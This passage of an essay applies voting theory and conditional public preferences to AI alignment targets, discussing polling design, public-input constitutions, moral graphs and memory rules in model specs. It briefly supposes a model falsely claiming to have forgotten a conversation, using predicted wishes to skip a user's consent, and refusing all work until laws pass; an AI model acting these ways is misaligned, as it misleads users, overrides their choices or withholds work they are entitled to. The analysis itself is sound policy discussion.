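When the vote on deployment comes first, deployment passes as before, and Group C, which opposed it, now joins Group A in voting for inspectors. When the vote on safeguards comes first and people vote for their favourite outcome, Groups B and C reject safeguards, and then Groups A and C reject deployment. If Group B looks ahead, it realises that deployment won't pass without safeguards, so it votes for inspectors even though it would rather not pay for them.

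None of these sequences ends with D alone. Lacy and Niou proved that voting in sequence on yes-or-no questions never produces a Condorcet loser. Endriss gives a short proof, which is that the final vote is between two complete outcomes, so the winner must have beaten at least one other outcome. But a sequence can still fail to select the Condorcet winner, as the third row of the table shows.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when there are many questions. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, assume that all voters look ahead perfectly and know each other's preferences. Even then, with ten questions and at least 201 voters, every voter can rank the winning package among the seven worst of 1,024. The researchers constructed these worst cases and do not present them as predictions, but they also show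 that changing the order of the questions cannot always prevent such results.

Voting in sequence takes longer and gives power to whoever sets the order. It also requires voters to trust that the later votes will happen. If deployment comes first, Group A votes for it expecting a vote on safeguards to follow. If that second vote never takes place, the group gets the outcome it likes least, so voters who doubt that the government will hold it have good reason to reject deployment. Lacy and Niou argue that legislatures are better suited to such decisions than referendums, because politicians can vote in sequence and trade votes more easily.

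Bowman, Hodge and Yu (2014), in *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem*, propose letting people revise their votes after seeing the results so far. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* reports that in computer simulations this often improves on a single vote and very rarely does worse. In the three-group example, if the provisional result is D alone, the final result depends on which group reacts first. If Group C responds first by voting for safeguards, the outcome becomes D with S. If Group A responds first by voting against deployment, the outcome becomes neither D nor S. After either change, no group can improve its position by changing its vote.

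### Asking conditional questions

A single ballot can imitate a sequence by asking three questions:

- Should hospitals use the AI system?
- If they do, should inspectors check it?
- If they do not, should the country pay for inspectors anyway?

With these questions, often called a contingent ballot, the three groups choose D with S. They need no second round of voting, so nobody has to worry that it might not happen. The order of the questions still matters. If the ballot asked about inspectors first and then about deployment with and without them, and people answered the first question according to their favourite outcome, the result would be neither inspectors nor deployment.

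The number of conditional questions grows almost as fast as the number of packages. Each new issue needs a question for every combination of earlier results, so three issues need seven questions, five need 31, and *n* need 2*ⁿ* − 1.

A CP-net can reduce this number if some issues do not affect each other. Suppose a person's view on deployment depends on payment, transparency, consent and control, but her views on those four do not depend on any other issue. She then needs to answer 20 questions, 16 about deployment (one for each combination of the four conditions) and one about each condition. Researchers could shorten the survey further by showing each respondent a few random combinations, as in a conjoint experiment, but they would then learn little about any one person's full set of conditions.

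### What a poll must ask

A pollster could find out which outcome a majority prefers in the example by asking everyone three questions. Would they rather have the AI with inspectors or no AI? Would they rather have the AI without inspectors or no AI? If hospitals do use the AI, should there be inspectors? The answers would be 67% for AI with inspectors, 33% for AI without them, and 67% for inspectors. The pollster could leave out the option of inspectors without AI, because all three groups would rather have neither AI nor inspectors. The AI Policy Institute's comparisons of safety standards, a ban and no regulation have this form.

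Each question should specify what happens if the respondent says no. Otherwise some people will compare AI with no AI, and others will compare it with AI under weaker rules. Randomising the order of the questions would let the pollster see whether an earlier question changes what people assume in a later one. Totals for each comparison are enough to find a Condorcet winner, though not to count switchers exactly.

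Average ratings lose most of this information. Suppose that people rate their favourite outcome 3, the next 2, then 1 and 0. The three groups would give these averages:

| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 2 | 1 |
| No deployment | 1 | 2 |

Outcomes average 1.5 with or without deployment, and with or without safeguards. A researcher who reported only the average effect of each feature would conclude that neither made any difference, although deployment raises the average by a point when there are safeguards and lowers it by a point when there are none.

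Even the four separate averages do not show how many people set a condition. In a second country, half the voters could rank D with S first, then D alone, neither and S alone, while the other half share Group C's ranking. The averages would be the same as in the first country, but there would be no switchers, because half the voters prefer AI to no AI with or without inspectors and half oppose it either way. Adding inspectors would produce a majority who prefer having the AI to having neither in the first country, but not in the second.

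Average ratings reflect how strongly people feel, which pairwise majorities don't capture. A pollster can provide the data needed to calculate both by asking each person to rate every package and publishing the individual answers without names.

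## Conditional preferences in alignment targets

After a survey has accurately recorded people's conditional preferences, a developer still has to turn them into an alignment target for training its models. Conditions can easily be lost at this stage. The methods developers have tried so far mostly produce rules about what a model should write, while many of the public's conditions concern what companies and governments do.

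### Public input into models' rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Huang, Siddarth and colleagues believe the project produced the first language model trained on principles collected from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and statements that were unclear, offensive or irrelevant.

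Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a score:

score = share who agree in one group × share who agree in the other

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other supported a statement, it would score 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), just below the cut-off of about 0.723. This kind of scoring can favour conditional rules. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of the other agree that a chatbot should use people's past conversations. That statement scores 0.28 and fails. If 90% and 85% agree that the chatbot should use them as long as users know, the conditional version scores 0.765 and passes, but only if someone thinks of submitting it.

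The researchers then reworded the successful statements for Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible responses against written principles. The rewording weakened some conditions. For example, "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence". This turned a strict "only if" into a "more willing if", because the model still picks a response when neither one meets the condition.

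Conditions that participants didn't state were also lost. One principle was to choose the "least scary" response, and the model declined when a user asked for a very scary story about death. Most participants would presumably have made an exception for users who wanted to be scared.

The researchers also removed statements that a model could not follow by choosing its words, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This rule would have excluded conditions about payment, such as a demand that AI companies pay artists.

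The model trained on the 75 public principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and was about as good at language and maths. The project was an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries about the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts and explained their choices, without reviewing the Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and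 criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI revised its guidelines on political content but did not adopt a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults. That proposal required users to be adults, but a chatbot can't reliably tell a user's age from a conversation, so someone else would have to check it.

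Rankings can show that a preference is conditional only if people judge the same response with and without the condition. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants did not have to weigh one principle against another. Participants could still state conditions in their written explanations, but a condition would reach the Spec only if whoever drafted the proposal noticed it.

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports their answers to open questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. People could state conditions in their own words, but Claude then sorted each person's main hope into one category and any worries into others. For example, an Israeli lawyer who used AI to review contracts also feared losing the ability to read without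 it. The categories record a hope and a worry, but not whether the worry limits what the lawyer would accept. About 22% of participants worried about losing human autonomy, for example because AI might make decisions without oversight. Because only Claude account holders were invited, the interviews left out people who refuse to use AI at all. Anthropic presents the results as a description of people's hopes and fears, not as votes on Claude's rules.

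### Oversight in the 2026 documents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally puts safety first when Claude's aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight while models may still have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic makes the final decisions about that oversight through its own decision-making processes. The constitution bases this authority on Anthropic's legal responsibility for Claude, not on any special wisdom. Anthropic sought comments on the document from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

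OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announces a version built around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. A new section tells models to support oversight and accept correction and shutdown. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions investment in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment", and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI will keep improving the document as it learns from research, use and feedback. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

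Both documents protect human control, but mainly control by the developer and its customers. People who make human control a condition for accepting AI may have a different kind in mind. Anthropic's own survey found that few Americans trust AI companies with such decisions.

### Four views of what a target should contain

Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to use methods from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to combine people's preferences. Their best argument is that developers already combine preferences, often without thinking about how. When a company trains a model on ratings from people who disagree, some rule determines whose ratings prevail, and it is better to choose one with known properties than to end up with one by accident. The main objection is that a voting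 rule can use only the answers people give, so separate votes on linked questions such as AI and safeguards can fail to record that some people accept AI only with safeguards.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, an OpenAI-funded project, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose an alignment target made of values tied to contexts. A chatbot asks people how an AI should answer a difficult prompt and what they would attend to in making a good choice. Participants then compare pairs of values, judging whether someone who moved from one to the other in that context would have become wiser. Their answers form a network called a moral graph, in which arrows lead to the wiser values. The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and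 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out on top.

A moral graph is attractive for representing conditional preferences because it records when a value applies and the concern behind it. For example, Ana may say that a chatbot needs her consent to use old conversations, when she mainly fears that her employer will learn about her health. A model with this information could protect her in situations that nobody had thought to ask about.

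However, the two 89% figures measure satisfaction with the process, not whether the values are good or whether a model trained on them would behave well. An AI interviewer may also steer people towards the values it suggests. The contexts in the trial were situations that users bring to a chatbot, whereas the chatbot could not recognise a context such as "when the company has paid its photographers".

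In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for aligning each system with norms suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with preferences. These would be norms that the people affected could agree on. People who want very different things can often agree on how a doctor or a librarian should behave. Such norms also include conditions, like those on what a doctor may do with a patient's information. But photographers and AI companies have argued for years without agreeing on terms for training, and whoever decides what they *could* agree on has a great deal of power. Relying on actual agreements is also a problem, because the side that needs a deal more may accept poor terms.

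Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggests that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, where those wishes agree. Some of the evidence on conditions supports this. For example, many participants in Meta's forum stopped wanting constant reminders that a chatbot was a machine, so following their first answers would have given them something they did not want on reflection.

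But nobody can check a prediction of what people would want, so a developer could use one to overrule a refusal. Predictions are especially poor substitutes for consent, because a person who wants to be asked is not satisfied by a correct guess at her answer. For individual users, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of her decision as her actual decision. Yudkowsky was writing about humanity's combined wishes, so the warning does not refute his whole proposal, though checking the prediction is an even greater problem at that scale.

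An alignment target that has to include conditions seems best written as norms for a role, because norms can state who may do what and when. The other views are more useful for finding and testing those norms. Votes can show how many people accept a norm, interviews can bring out the reasons for it, and deliberation is a modest, checkable way to ask what people would want if they knew more.

### When the condition is not met

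Suppose Ana tells a chatbot in spring that she is behind on her rent, and in autumn she asks it which camera to buy. The chatbot could use the earlier remark to suggest cheap cameras. Suppose also that most people accept this use of old conversations only if users know about it.

A developer could ignore the condition and record only that people like the feature. It could have the chatbot behave as if people had refused until the company has told them. Or it could write a separate instruction for each case.

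| Does Ana know that the chatbot uses old conversations? | Ignore the condition | Withhold acceptance | Separate instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Suggests cheap cameras | Suggests cheap cameras | Suggests cheap cameras and explains why if she asks |
| No | Suggests cheap cameras | Answers as if she had never mentioned rent | Tells her about the earlier remark and asks whether to consider it |
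| The chatbot cannot tell | Suggests cheap cameras | Answers as if she had never mentioned rent | Asks first if the remark is sensitive, otherwise says where the suggestion came from |

Ignoring the condition is simple, and it suits people who would accept the feature anyway. But after discussing the issue in Meta's forum, only about a third of American participants still favoured using past conversations without telling users. Ignoring the condition also removes the developer's incentive to tell users, since the chatbot behaves the same whether or not they know.

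Withholding acceptance gives switchers what they asked for, and a company that wants the feature has to earn their acceptance. But doing nothing can also cause harm. If Ana mentioned a nut allergy in spring and asks for a biscuit recipe in autumn, a chatbot that disregards the allergy could put her in hospital. People who tell a pollster they oppose secret use of their conversations are probably not thinking of such cases.

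Separate instructions can deal with the allergy, and they let the chatbot itself meet the condition by telling her. But the cases multiply with every further condition, and no list will cover everything users say. A sensible compromise is to withhold acceptance by default and write separate instructions for cases where silence would be dangerous or where the chatbot can fix the problem by asking.

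Often the chatbot will not know whether the condition holds. Let *c* be the probability that Ana knows about the feature, *B* the benefit of using her remark if she does, and *L* the loss if she doesn't. If the chatbot cannot ask, using the remark does more good than harm on average when

*cB* > (1 − *c*)*L*

For a sensitive remark, where the loss is nine times the benefit, the chatbot would have to be more than 90% sure. If its users are no better informed than the Instagram users in noyb's survey, *c* is about 0.4 and the loss must be less than two thirds of the benefit. This calculation suits people who set a condition in exchange for accepting a risk, but someone who thinks she has a right to know would object to the chatbot weighing the loss against the benefit at all.

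The October 2026 Model Spec comes closest to separate instructions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, describes the spec's new section on memories and other context. A model should not use a memory merely because it is available, but should weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated information or the wrong audience. When a matter is unclear or sensitive, it should disclose its assumption or ask. If asked how it used context, it should answer fully and correctly. In one example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this.

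Few people would disagree with that example, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. The rent remark is a harder case. By his account, a model should work such information in silently or naturally when it can. Ana would then learn why she was seeing cheap cameras only if she asked. That is reasonable if she already knows that the chatbot remembers things, so the Spec's approach seems to depend on her having learned this elsewhere in the product.

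### Conditions a model cannot meet

A model can meet some conditions itself, but others depend on the developer or on the law.

| Condition | Who can meet it | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Users know they are talking to a machine | The model | Tell them |
| A person approves risky actions | The model, if the developer builds in a pause | Ask and wait |
| Users can delete past conversations | The developer | Explain how, and never claim a deletion it cannot confirm |
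| Photographers get paid for training data | The developer, or a government that requires it | Answer truthfully if someone asks |
| Independent inspectors check the system | Mainly a government | Avoid hiding anything from them |

The Spec covers part of the second and third rows. KIberblick mentions an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed, and a rule against telling users that something has been deleted when the model does not know. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), notes that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk, and OpenAI staff described memory on the company's podcast as a product feature outside the Spec. So the Spec guides what a model does with a memory, while product designers decide what to store and for how long.

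Whether the rule of withholding acceptance makes sense depends on who applies it. About half of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll would accept more powerful AI only with safety standards. A model that applied the rule to that condition would have to refuse all work until Congress passed a law. Its users would suffer for something they had no power over, and an AI system would be pressuring a legislature, which is hardly what people mean by staying in control. A developer can sensibly apply the rule by not building or releasing the model, and a government by not licensing it.

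This supports the view that the law, rather than a model's values, should handle payment and regulation. A law on payment can define who counts as a creator, set up a body to distribute the money and let courts settle disputes. Voters can also remove the legislators who wrote it, whereas a single company decides its model's values. If a company made its chatbot refuse to discuss photography until photographers had been paid, the company would be taking sides in an unsettled political argument based on its own reading of some polls.

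The reply is that the objection settles who should enforce a condition, but not what an alignment target should record in the meantime. If the target leaves out payment because a model can't pay anyone, it records people who accept training only with payment as accepting it without payment. The company can then say its model follows the public's wishes. A law may also come too late to restore acceptance. Artists on DeviantArt were still posting less long after the site gave them the default they wanted.

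The objection about enforcement and the reply about the record both have merit. A developer could keep one list of rules for the model and another of conditions that the public has set for the company and the government, and publish which conditions have been met. The model would only need to be honest about the second list. If Ana asked whether the company had paid for the photographs it trained on, the model should tell her, or admit that it doesn't know. Huang and colleagues give a related warning that their own method, which does not cover public input into how AI companies are organised and governed, could distract from that work.

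### Conditions met in name only

A company can also meet the wording of a condition and leave people no better off. It can send a notification that most users forget, offer a setting that changes almost nothing, or pay each photographer a cent. A model can similarly tell a user that it has forgotten a conversation when it has only stopped mentioning it.

Some training methods may reward a reply that sounds respectful of privacy as much as one that protects it. For example, one of the principles from Anthropic's public process was "Choose the response that least invades privacy". A model that follows this principle compares two pieces of text, and the comparison does not measure what the company stores.

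Stating the purpose of a condition helps. For example, "Tell users, so that they can decide whether to continue" rules out a notice on page 40 of the terms of service. The October Spec relies on the same idea when it tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of their instructions, and not to get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. But a model could also use the purpose to justify skipping the condition. It might conclude that Ana would obviously agree and that asking would waste her time, which brings back the problem of predicted wishes. A safer rule would let the model use the purpose to make a condition stricter, but never to waive it.

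Developers could also define a condition by the result it should produce. To find out whether users know that a chatbot uses old conversations, a developer could ask a random sample what the chatbot remembers about them and how to delete it, and count the condition as met only if, say, 80% answered correctly. Testers could check whether users control their data by deleting a conversation and then trying to get the chatbot to repeat it. Somebody other than the developer should run these tests, since the developer gains from passing them. The model cannot replace an outside tester, because it usually cannot verify a statement in its instructions that a user has consented.

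Public input can be nominal in the same way. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the people it had surveyed, so its interpretation may not match what they meant. Developers could show participants the finished rule, describe what the model will do when the condition holds and when it doesn't, and ask whether they still agree.
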